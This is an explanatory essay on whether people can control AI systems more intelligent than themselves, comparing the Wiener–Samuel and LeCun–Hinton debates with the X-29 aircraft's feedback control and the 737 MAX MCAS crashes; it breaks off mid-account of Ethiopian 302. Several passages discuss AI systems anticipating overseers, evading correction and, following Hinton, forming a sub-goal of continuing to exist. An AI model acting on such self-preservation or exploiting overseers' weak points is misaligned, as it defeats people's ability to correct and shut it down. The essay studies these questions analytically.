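# Does being outmatched weaken control over intelligent systems in a way it does not over machines?

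## The two arguments about controlling something more capable than oneself

People control many machines that are far stronger and faster than they are. A tower crane lifts loads that would crush its operator, but the operator directs it with levers, and nobody treats its strength as a reason to doubt that control. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether people can also control machines that are more intelligent than they are.

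Since at least 1960, scientists have given two answers to the question of whether people can control something more capable than themselves. According to the argument from machines, people control powerful machines by designing them, and careful design can keep an AI system obedient because it is one more such machine. According to the argument from intelligence, people control machines by thinking. An operator can control a crane because the operator does all the thinking, which isn't true of a machine that thinks better than its operator. In AI safety, the field that works to prevent harm from AI systems, the argument from machines supports patient engineering and testing, while the argument from intelligence supports caution about building such systems at all, or finding some other basis for trusting them.

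### Capability, power and control

Capability is what a system can do when given a task. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, which takes resources and access as well as capability. A program that could run a power station has no power over one until somebody connects it to the controls. An official of mediocre ability may have considerable power through a budget and the authority to approve decisions. One school of AI policy builds on this difference between capability and power. A capability asymmetry is a gap in capability between a controller and what it controls. The gap may be in strength, speed, knowledge or intelligence, and each side can be ahead in a different respect, as when a crane is stronger than its operator but less intelligent. Both sides of the debate use "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to predict events and find ways of reaching a goal, including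 in situations that nobody planned for.

Control is the hardest of these words to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that even writers who discuss losing control of AI at length seldom say what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody desires. The definition excludes foregone conclusions because a person who wants the sun to rise gets that every morning without controlling the sunrise.

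The definition separates the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them. On a building site, the contractor is the entity, and the system includes the crane, its operator, the crew who attach the loads and the radio between them. To be in control, the entity must be able to set and change goals. Its system must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way (the principle of requisite variety). The goals of the system's parts must also agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

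On this account, control is relative to a person and to a level. A taxi passenger doesn't control the steering but has a great deal of control over the destination. People can also lose control without anything else gaining it, if a disruption keeps them from their goals. Chin and colleagues therefore hold that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Much of the literature they review defines losing control more narrowly, as failing to constrain the AI system itself. The two arguments concern control in this narrower sense, but the wider definition provides a useful test of success, which is whether the controller still gets what it set out to get.

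### The premises and their weak points

The argument from machines runs as follows.

1. People reliably control machines that far surpass them in strength and speed.
2. They can do this because they design the machines, and a machine does only what its design makes it do.
3. An AI system is a machine that people design.
4. So people can keep a highly capable AI system obedient by designing it well.

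A critic can attack the word "reliably", since people learned to control many machines through a long run of accidents. A critic can also question the claim about design, because a designer may be unable to predict what a machine will do even if the design determines all of it. The claim that people design AI systems depends on whether "design" includes training, in which a computer adjusts a network's internal settings until its outputs score well, and no engineer writes the rules of its behaviour. Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because the record of success is with machines that exceed people in strength and speed, and the conclusion is about systems that exceed them in intelligence.

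The argument from intelligence has a similar shape.

1. People control stronger things by out-thinking them: they foresee what the thing will do and arrange matters to suit themselves.
2. A system more intelligent than its overseer (the person, institution or weaker model that checks and corrects it) would foresee the overseer's moves better than the overseer foresees the system's.
3. Such a system would have goals that correction might frustrate, and so a reason to evade correction.
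4. So the overseer cannot count on controlling it as people control stronger machines.

The opening premise here is arguably too narrow. People also control things through physical access, law, payment and habit, and sometimes because the other party wants the same outcome. The claim about foresight overlooks the difference between capability and power, since a system that foresees all of the overseer's moves may still be unable to counter any of them. Most of the modern dispute is about the premise about the system's goals. Without that premise, the argument shows only that the system could evade control, which is much less alarming than showing that it would.

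The two conclusions, that good design can achieve obedience and that the familiar methods do not guarantee it, do not strictly contradict each other. A person could accept both and conclude that a solution exists but nobody has found it yet.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Both arguments appeared in recognisable form in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked what he took to be the ordinary person's belief that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, and so "a machine which man has made must remain continually subject to man". This is very nearly the argument from machines. Wiener thought the argument had been more defensible a century earlier,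 when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule mankind. The machines of Butler's time were less hazardous because "they involved only power, not a certain degree of thinking and communication". By power Wiener meant physical force, which in the terms above is one kind of capability.

The passage that later writers quote most readily compares the machine with a slave. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but Wiener wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This claim is weak as history because he named no slave or master, but it works better as a description of a mechanism. A helper is useful because it can work out for itself what to do, and the same ability lets it work out things its master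 has not thought of.

Wiener's argument about speed is stronger, and it does not depend on superior intelligence. He conceded that people may be able to understand, sooner or later, the behaviour of any machine they build. But they may understand it only after the machine has finished its task, just as a driver may hit a wall before reacting to it. Wiener compared the overseer's position with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. An overseer who has a working off-switch but does not learn in time what the machine is doing is in much the same condition. In Chin and colleagues' terms, sensing has failed while intervention still works. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should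 have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory prevents him from stopping it. If this is right, people can lose control even of machines by understanding them too late, which is a problem for the argument from machines.

He also pointed to programs that learn. A simple checkers program scored each possible move by weighing factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then played the highest-scoring move. A learning program also went back over the record of past games, calculated which weights went with winning, and used those weights in later play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat their programmers, and he concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

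That conclusion goes too far. The programmer wanted a program that played checkers well and got one, so judged by whether he could set a goal and achieve it, his control had, if anything, grown. He had lost the ability to predict the program's moves. Whether such a loss matters depends on how well the program's goal matches the programmer's own, and in checkers the match is close to perfect. It might not be in Wiener's next example, a machine that learns nuclear war from a war game. If the game's rules for victory left out the country's survival, the machine could win by those rules and sacrifice that survival. For any machine too fast to interrupt, Wiener advised making certain beforehand that its built-in purpose is the one "we really desire".

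Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had built a checkers program of this kind, replied in *Science* that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote, and its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his objection to Wiener: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel allowed for the occasional malfunction, but he thought anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

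Samuel was right that a program's behaviour comes from its maker, but this does not show that the maker can foresee what the machine will do or correct it in time, which was Wiener's main point. The consequences of a tax law come from a text that legislators wrote, yet they still surprise the legislators. The machine's lack of a will does not settle much either. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, aelkus recounts that Wiener asked in a later book how a creature could beat its creator at a game, and found that three conditions suffice: the legal moves are knowable, a clear criterion scores them, and the player can adjust its play to score higher. None of these requires a will or conscious thought. An opponent that adapts in this way is more dangerous than one that lashes out at random, because it responds to the other side's play.

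The same essay warns that Wiener's heirs argue in a circle if they assume an endlessly adaptive opponent and safeguards that are always finite, because those assumptions already imply that nothing can stop the opponent. Wiener himself did not go so far. In a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger of machines getting the upper hand "essentially intellectual laziness", which is a fault people can correct.

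Samuel did not retreat. AI, wrote Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He gave a fuller defence to the magazine *Fortune* two years later. By then his program beat him consistently, as Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported, and Samuel put this down to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, and not to any technique beyond human knowledge. Teaching a machine to be intelligent, he argued, takes more understanding than the intelligence the machine simulates, so that people "will necessarily be on top". (The program's standing also needs some deflating. It won a single game in a publicised match against Robert Nealey in 1962, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that the achievement became exaggerated over time.)

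Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of its makers. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night, because too little was known of the brain's connections. He expected that if anyone did make progress towards it, people's ability to control the result would grow with their understanding of it. This part of his defence has fared badly, because developers now build very capable networks of artificial neurons well before they understand how such networks think. Training adjusts the strength of the connections automatically, as a device called the Perceptron was already doing on a small scale when Burck wrote.

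### LeCun's turbojets and Hinton's question

The best-known modern spokesmen for the two sides, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, are former allies. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument from machines by comparing AI with aircraft in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said that expecting the first superintelligent system to escape as soon as it is switched on is like expecting engineers to build the first transatlantic jet and load it with a thousand passengers without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning. Almost anyone can think of ways a turbojet could blow up, but few people have the expertise to design a reliable one, and LeCun sees the same difference between worrying about AI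 and engineering it. He proposes hard-wiring a set of objectives into the system so that "by construction" it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks writing the guardrails would be hard but manageable, somewhat like writing laws for people. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a later talk in which he again described systems that are safe by construction and compared the risk with that of flying.

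TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's comparison, saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind aviation safety. Trial and error works when each failure is visible and leaves enough people alive to correct it. It also works for turbojets because they behave the same on a test stand as in the air, whether or not an inspector is watching. LeCun's parallel with laws also counts partly against him, since people find loopholes in laws, and societies need police and courts to enforce them. And his guardrails are for a kind of system that he hopes to see built. He told TIME that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system, and that engineers have not begun to solve the safety problem. He argues that the problem can be solved, which is a weaker claim than that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are under control.

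In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the technologist James Manyika, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He is still confident about controlling them, and he denies that intelligence brings a wish to rule. He told TIME that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, that orangutans are clever and lack it, and that the cleverest people are mostly not the ones who want to lead. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a social media post in which he complains that the debate about existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance. Elsewhere he has likened future AI systems to a staff of smart people working for someone less smart.

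Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, argues the other side with a question. On the *Big Technology Podcast* in 2026, he asked Alex Kantrowitz how many examples he knew of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one, and Kantrowitz answered "Zero," according to Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*.

Hinton expects trouble even from a system with no lust for power, so the example of the orangutans does not answer his argument. He argues that a system that can reason will see that it cannot achieve the goals people gave it if it ceases to exist, and so will form "the sub-goal of continuing to exist", even if nobody builds in an instinct for survival. This sub-goal belongs to Samuel's category of subsidiary intentions, which Samuel offered as a comfort. But if a machine can derive new goals from the ones its makers specify, the makers need to know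 which goals it will derive, and Samuel gave them no way to find out. Hinton's argument also has a gap. Staying in existence would help a system reach a goal, but how strongly the system will pursue it, and whether it will do so against an explicit instruction to stop, depends on what its training has produced.

The question is weaker evidence than its rhetorical force suggests. Hinton has supplied one example himself. According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The baby gets fed because its mother cares whether it is fed, which counts against the premise that control must work by out-thinking. The baby's control is also narrow, since it can summon its mother at night but has no say in where the family lives. Other examples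 are scarce, but hardly any creature has ever tried to build and direct something much more intelligent than itself, so the scarcity is little evidence of how often such attempts fail. It also means that nobody can cite a past success as reassurance.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where optimists and pessimists about AI risk differ. The study used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI risk from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, then compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were over causes, 26 per cent were over forecasts, and only 11 per cent were over values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability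 will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues summarise the existential-risk debate as design versus emergence, with AI seen either as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control or as a process that develops in ways they cannot foresee. The guests of one podcast are not a sample of expert opinion, and the study does not judge who is right. But the finding suggests that evidence could help resolve this dispute, as it could not if the two sides disagreed mainly about values.

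### Features that might make the difference

If being outmatched in intelligence does weaken control in a special way, some particular feature of intelligent systems must be responsible. Participants in the debate have proposed these:

- Pursuing goals: the system selects actions for their results, so when a correction blocks one route it may look for another.
- Anticipating the overseer: the system chooses its behaviour in the light of what it expects the overseer to see and do.
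- An open range of actions: nobody can list beforehand what the system might do, as an engineer can list the movements of a crane.
- Learned behaviour: training produces what the system does, and no engineer's plan sets it out.
- Output that the overseer cannot check: the overseer lacks the knowledge or the time to tell good work from bad.
- Speed: the system acts before the overseer can respond.
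- The dependence of others: people come to rely on the system so heavily that they cannot afford to switch it off.

Speed and dependence occur even in machines with no intelligence, as Wiener's bottle factory shows for speed, and some systems that outperform people at mental work lack most of the listed features. A test is possible because the cases combine these features differently: two aircraft, the arrival of the snowmobile in a herding community, chess engines, human subordinates, a game-theoretic model, experiments with weak judges and strong models, a policy proposal and the AI incidents of 2026. If one feature weakens control by itself, control should suffer wherever that feature occurs, in an aircraft as much as in an AI system. If it weakens control only in combination with others, comparing the cases should show which ones.

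## The X-29, an aircraft no pilot could fly unaided

The X-29 was an American research aircraft of the 1980s with forward-swept wings. Like every jet, it was far stronger than its pilot, with an engine that produced 16,000 pounds of thrust. Unusually, it was also too quick, because without constant correction its nose would have pitched up or down faster than any pilot could react. Yet test pilots flew it for nearly eight years without losing an aircraft. The X-29 had no goals and did not anticipate what anybody would do, so it lets us examine speed separately from most of the other features that might set intelligent systems apart. It is also simple enough that engineers can calculate how much information a controller needs.

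### Why its designers made it unstable

Grumman built two X-29s under an $87 million contract, and the first flew in December 1984, according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021). NASA counts 436 flights by the pair through August 1992. Their wings swept forward, and two smaller wings ahead of them, called canards, were the main means of raising and lowering the nose.

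An aircraft's stability depends on where its lift acts. If the lift acts behind the centre of gravity, a gust that raises the nose also increases the lift, which pushes the nose back down. A dart's feathers work the same way. If the lift acts in front of the centre of gravity, the extra lift pushes the nose further up, which increases the lift again, so the error keeps growing.

The X-29's designers chose that second arrangement deliberately. Gunter Stein worked at Honeywell, which supplied the aircraft's control hardware and software, and Stein (2003) explained the choice in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a lecture he gave in 1989. In a stable aircraft the tail has to push downwards to keep the whole in balance, which works against the lift of the wings, and the tail adds weight. A less stable aircraft wastes less lift and responds faster to commands. The designers wanted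 only a modest instability, at supersonic speeds. But the point where lift acts moves forward as an aircraft slows to below the speed of sound, so an aircraft that is slightly unstable above that speed is violently unstable below it. (The hoped-for overall saving in drag never appeared in the flight tests, though the handling at steep angles was excellent.)

Engineers measure this kind of instability by how far ahead of the balance point the lift acts, as a percentage of the wing's width from front to back. The figure was 5 and 8 per cent for two earlier unstable research aircraft, and nearly 40 per cent for the X-29. In *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*, Gera (1986) recalled that before its first flight the X-29 had seemed "like a reversed weather vane".

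With the X-29's computers off in slow flight, a pitch error would double every 0.12 seconds, from 5 degrees to 10 and then to 20, according to NASA research pilot Rogers Smith in NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015). "No human operator could stabilize it," Smith says. The Wright brothers' Flyer was unstable too, but its errors took half a second to double, and Smith calls even that "barely flyable".

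A person balancing a stick by eye typically takes about 0.3 seconds to turn what they see into a movement, according to earlier research cited in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016). In that time, an error would grow by about half in the Flyer and sixfold in the X-29. If an X-29 pilot noticed the nose 2 degrees too high, the error would have reached 12 degrees by the time they applied a 2-degree correction. A skilled pilot might try to allow for the growth in advance, but any misjudgement would grow just as fast. The paper also gives a formula for the minimum amount by which a controller with a delay must magnify its own measurement errors in the worst case, and the formula has no term for skill. For a delay of 0.3 seconds and the X-29's growth rate, that minimum is also a factor of six.

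### How feedback kept it flying

The X-29's computers used feedback, which means they repeatedly corrected the aircraft, measuring the result of each correction before making the next.

1. Sense: gyroscopes and accelerometers measured how fast the nose was turning and how the aircraft was accelerating.
2. Decide: computers compared those measurements with what the pilot had asked for through the stick, and worked out how far to move each control surface.
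3. Act: hydraulic rams moved the canards, the flaps on the wings and two further flaps beside the tail.

According to NASA, the X-29's computers sent up to 40 commands a second. An error could grow by about 16 per cent between commands, whereas it would have grown by 500 per cent in the time a pilot took to react. A small error takes little force to correct, so a controller that detects errors early can manage with much weaker controls than one that detects them late.

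The pilot stayed in charge throughout. He decided where the aircraft should go and how sharply it should turn, and the computers held it steady. Pilots reported excellent control with the nose pointed as much as 45 degrees above the oncoming air. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the pilot was the entity that set the goals, and the computers were part of the system he used to reach them. Giving up direct control of the canards, which he could not have managed anyway, let him control an aircraft he could not otherwise have flown.

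The pilot also depended on the computers completely. Stein writes of flying such an aircraft that "if the controller fails, you eject or you die." By his figures, even very good electronic equipment fails about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours of use, so the X-29 carried three digital computers. If one went wrong, the other two could outvote it. Voting does not help if all three share a design error, so the aircraft also had three analogue backups with simpler control rules and different electronics. NASA estimated that total failure was about as likely as mechanical failure in an ordinary aircraft.

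### How close the margin was

Stein's account is less reassuring than NASA's. The teams designing the control rules used modern software that hid a basic difficulty, and they discovered only at the last moment that the aircraft was "almost too unstable to control" with the hardware they had.

The difficulty comes from Bode's integral, an early result in feedback theory. Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies, such as slow drifts, must magnify them at others. Stein compares the engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. The two effects can at best balance in a stable system, but in an unstable one the magnification always exceeds the suppression, by an amount proportional to how fast errors grow.

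Engineers can spread the unwanted magnification only over frequencies at which the hardware behaves predictably. The X-29's fuselage began to bend at about seven cycles a second, and the computers' sampling rate set a similar limit. Stein calculates that, within that range, even the best possible controller would magnify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. Military rules required the control loop to tolerate 45 degrees of unexpected phase lag, but a realistic version of the best design tolerated only 35. Several teams looked for a better design and failed, as the mathematics implied they would, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

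Every unstable system has a second limit, which is how strong and how fast its corrections can be. An aircraft's control surfaces can move only so far and so fast, and once an error outgrows the strongest correction available, even perfect knowledge of the error does not help. In Stein's simulations, the X-29 followed modest commands but went out of control when the commands were only slightly larger. The Swedish Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed in 1989 and 1993 after oscillations in which its control surfaces could not keep up.

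Stein treats the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant as the same kind of problem, but with no margin left. His facts come from a seminar held that year, so his account predates later investigations. At low power the reactor was unstable, because steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction and a stronger reaction made more steam. Operating rules forbade running it at low power for long, but nothing enforced them. On the night of the accident, the operators let the power fall too low, then pulled out control rods, which damp the reaction, to raise it again. By Stein's account, they left six to eight rods in the reactor when the rules required at least 30, and they switched off circuits that would have shut it down automatically. When the steam began to build, the automatic controller drove in every rod it had at full speed. The rods were too weak and too slow, and power rose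 to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

Stein estimates from the final surge that the reactor's errors took between a third and half a second to double, three to four times as long as the X-29's. The reactor was nevertheless lost, while the X-29 was not. The reactor's controller detected the surge and chose the right response, but the operators had already used up most of the means of carrying it out.

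### The minimum flow of information

The controller of an unstable system also needs information at a minimum rate, which is given by the data-rate theorem, a result in control theory. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as a requirement that the information reaching the controller keep pace with how fast the system's errors grow.

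Suppose the computers' data place the nose somewhere within a range one degree wide. If no new measurement arrives for one doubling time, every possible error doubles, and the range becomes two degrees wide. Moving the canards shifts all the possible positions together and leaves the range just as wide. If a sensor then reports whether the nose is in the upper or lower half of the range, that single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, narrows the range to one degree again. The controller therefore needs at least one bit for every doubling time, however much force it can apply.

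In symbols, let errors grow at a rate p, so that after t seconds they are e^(pt) times as large. A flow of R bits per second can shrink the uncertainty by a factor of 2^(Rt) in the same time. To keep up, 2^(Rt) must exceed e^(pt), which gives:

R > p / ln 2

Where a system is unstable in several ways at once, the growth rates add up, as Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2017), in *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels*, set out. In Stein's description the X-29's pitching motion had one unstable component, with p as high as 6 per second in some conditions. Since ln 2 is about 0.693:

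- doubling time = 0.693 / 6 = about 0.12 seconds, which agrees with Smith's figure
- minimum information = 6 / 0.693 = about 8.7 bits per second

This is an idealised lower bound, because Khojasteh and colleagues assume that the sensor measures the system exactly and the controller acts instantly and precisely. In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) proved that, for a system with one unstable component, any steady rate above the minimum is also enough to keep errors bounded on average, even if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. Those errors could still be too large for safe flight. Real designs use far higher rates. One 8-bit measurement taken 80 times a second, the sampling rate Stein gives for the X-29's computers, would supply 640 bits per second.

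The bound also helps explain why the pilot was a poor controller. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by Zheng and Meister that *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises, found that people produce only about 10 bits per second of useful output in tasks as different as typing and memorising. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure contested. If it is roughly right, steadying the nose would have taken nearly all of the pilot's capacity. His reaction time made the task harder still. A 0.3-second delay is about two and a half of the X-29's doubling times, so by the time his hand moved, the aircraft's motion would have cancelled more than two bits of what he had seen.

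Li and colleagues extend the theorem from the communication link to the sensors. If noise or distortion in a sensor destroys too much information about the unstable motion, no controller can recover it, however good. Greater intelligence in an overseer therefore cannot make up for an inability to observe the system.

The formula does not include weight or thrust. They can matter indirectly, by changing how fast errors grow, but extra weight or power alone does not make a system harder to stabilise. Leong and Doyle illustrate this with sticks. A short stick is harder to balance on the palm than a long one because it falls faster, and Stein equates flying the X-29 by hand with balancing a stick one foot long. A 20-kilogram gym bar is harder to hold up than a light stick of the same length, but no harder to balance.

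### Having enough responses

A controller needs information to know which response is right, but it must also be able to make that response. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, expressed this as the principle of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances require. The table below illustrates the principle for a simplified aircraft with three possible disturbances and three possible responses. Each cell gives the result of meeting the disturbance on the left with the response at the top.

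| Disturbance | Push the nose down | Push the nose up | Roll to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust raises the nose | Steady | Nose rises further | Nose high, banked right |
| Gust drops the nose | Nose falls further | Steady | Nose low, banked right |
| Gust drops the left wing | Left wing low, nose low | Left wing low, nose high | Steady |

Each disturbance has a different correct response. If a jammed control removes the right-hand column, neither of the remaining two will level the wings, even with a more intelligent pilot or a faster computer. If two disturbances shared a correct response, the controller could manage with fewer responses than disturbances, so the principle refers to the responses that disturbances require, not just the number of disturbances.

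The table also shows why variety and information are both necessary. A controller with all three responses but no information about which gust has struck must guess, and will be wrong two times in three. The Chernobyl controller had the opposite problem, since it had the information it needed but too little means left to act on it. For Chin and colleagues, requisite variety includes physical power, how often a system can intervene, and whether its decision-making uses everything available.

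### From power to information

These results make the argument from intelligence more precise. A controller needs information and a sufficient range of responses, but it does not need to be stronger than the thing it controls. A machine's greater strength therefore does not affect the controller's means of control, whereas greater intelligence makes the machine better than its controller at noticing, predicting and choosing responses, which control depends on.

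The claim about strength is nearly right. Chernobyl and the Gripen show that a controller needs enough force to correct the largest error it is likely to meet, but it does not need as much force as the system has. The X-29's canards could direct an aircraft weighing nearly eight tonnes because they pushed in the right place before the error had grown. A controller weaker than the system can usually keep control if it has that kind of leverage, which designers can build in.

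The data-rate theorem has no term for the intelligence of the system under control, which weakens the part of the argument about intelligence. The minimum data rate depends on how fast the system departs from where the controller wants it. The X-29 needs dozens of corrections every second even though it has no intelligence, while a brilliant system that stayed on course by itself would need few. Superior intelligence raises the demands on a controller only if it makes departures faster or harder to observe, or if the system uses its intelligence to direct departures at the controller's weak points.

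An aircraft does not choose its disturbances to defeat whoever is flying it. The X-29 never searched for the frequency at which its own fuselage would bend, or waited for two computers to fail before it pitched up. Suppose a controller lacks a response to one kind of gust. If the weather produces that gust on one flight in a thousand, the gap causes trouble only on those flights. An opponent that searches for weak points and can produce any gust it likes could use the same gap to cause trouble on every flight, even though Ashby's table is the same in both cases.

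The engineers could also trust their flight tests because the aircraft, like LeCun's turbojet, behaved the same whether or not anybody was testing it. Gera describes tests in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at a range of frequencies while instruments recorded the response. The measured margins of stability were close to the predictions, within about 20 per cent for the strength of the corrections and within 3 degrees for the lag. If the flight data differed unexpectedly from a prediction, the team stopped extending the tests until it understood why.

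The X-29 is good evidence that a controller can lack a needed ability and still keep control. Its pilot reacted far too slowly to fly it unaided, but he kept control because engineers gave him computers that could react for him. Reaction speed is one of a controller's own abilities, as intelligence is, so people who are outmatched in intelligence might also strengthen themselves with machines.

How far the X-29 example applies to intelligent systems depends on what kind of helper the human has. The X-29's computers had a narrow task with a precise measure of success. Engineers had written their rules and could rehearse each flight in a simulator, including the failures they feared. An overseer who needs help judging a more intelligent system's work may need a helper that is itself intelligent, and would then have to know whether to trust it. The X-29's computers also carried out the pilot's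 commands rather than overriding them. But designers can give automation the authority to override its operators, and a pilot may then have to work against a system meant to help.

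## The Boeing 737 MAX and the levels of control

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had automation of this kind. Its flight-control software included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019 it did so repeatedly because of false sensor readings, and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. MCAS followed its program throughout. It had no goals, could not learn and did not anticipate anyone's actions. The pilots still lost control of their aircraft, but Boeing and regulators later regained control of the fleet.

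### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and development tests showed that they would affect its handling when the nose was high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would need no new simulator training.

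Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged flaps on the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. For a lasting change, they trim the plane by tilting the whole stabilizer. They normally do this with thumb switches that run an electric motor, and MCAS ran the same motor.

1. With the autopilot off and the wing flaps up, a computer compared the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, with a threshold that depended on speed.
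2. If the reading was too high, the motor tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. It moved at 0.27 degrees a second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees, so a full movement took just over nine seconds.
3. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the thumb switches, which also reset the software.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, the movement began again.

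With a working sensor, this loop ends when the nose drops, the reading falls and the software returns the stabilizer to where it was. If the sensor always reads too high, the loop never ends. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

Two other details made MCAS hard to oppose. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to lower the nose even when a pilot was pulling back. With the flaps up, the pilots' thumb switches moved the stabilizer at the slower of two speeds while MCAS used the faster one, so a pilot needed more than a second to undo each second of MCAS trim.

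### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX with one that read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds the crew turned off the trim motor with a pair of cutout switches. They trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely. Afterward they reported some of the faults, but not the stall warning or their use of the switches.

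Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people and a different crew. A motor that shakes the control column to warn of a stall ran for most of the flight, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS activated for the first time, for ten seconds. The captain ordered the flaps out again, which disables MCAS, but they went back up less than three minutes later, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of it. Neither pilot had any reason to connect the flaps with MCAS, because MCAS was not in their manuals or training.

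MCAS then activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time. Meanwhile, the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much he had been trimming. The table, from KNKT's record, shows the first officer's last minute. Lower trim readings mean more nose-down trim, and the reading was 5.4 when he took over.

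| MCAS trims nose down | First officer trims nose up | Lowest trim reading | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | not given |
| 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

He trimmed against MCAS for 10 seconds, while MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds. Under the regulations, a pilot should never have to pull with more than 75 pounds of force, even briefly, but the recorder later showed a pull of 103 pounds. MCAS had just begun a fifth activation when the recording stopped.

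### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to warn pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim. According to the Ethiopian investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022), Ethiopian Airlines had added the warning to its flight manual before the fault occurred on one of its own aircraft.

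Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never passed 15.3. The first MCAS activation moved the trim from 4.6 units to 2.1, and the captain trimmed back for only two seconds. After the second activation, the first officer, who was 25 and had 361 flying hours, suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. MCAS triggered a third time five seconds later, but the stabilizer did not move.

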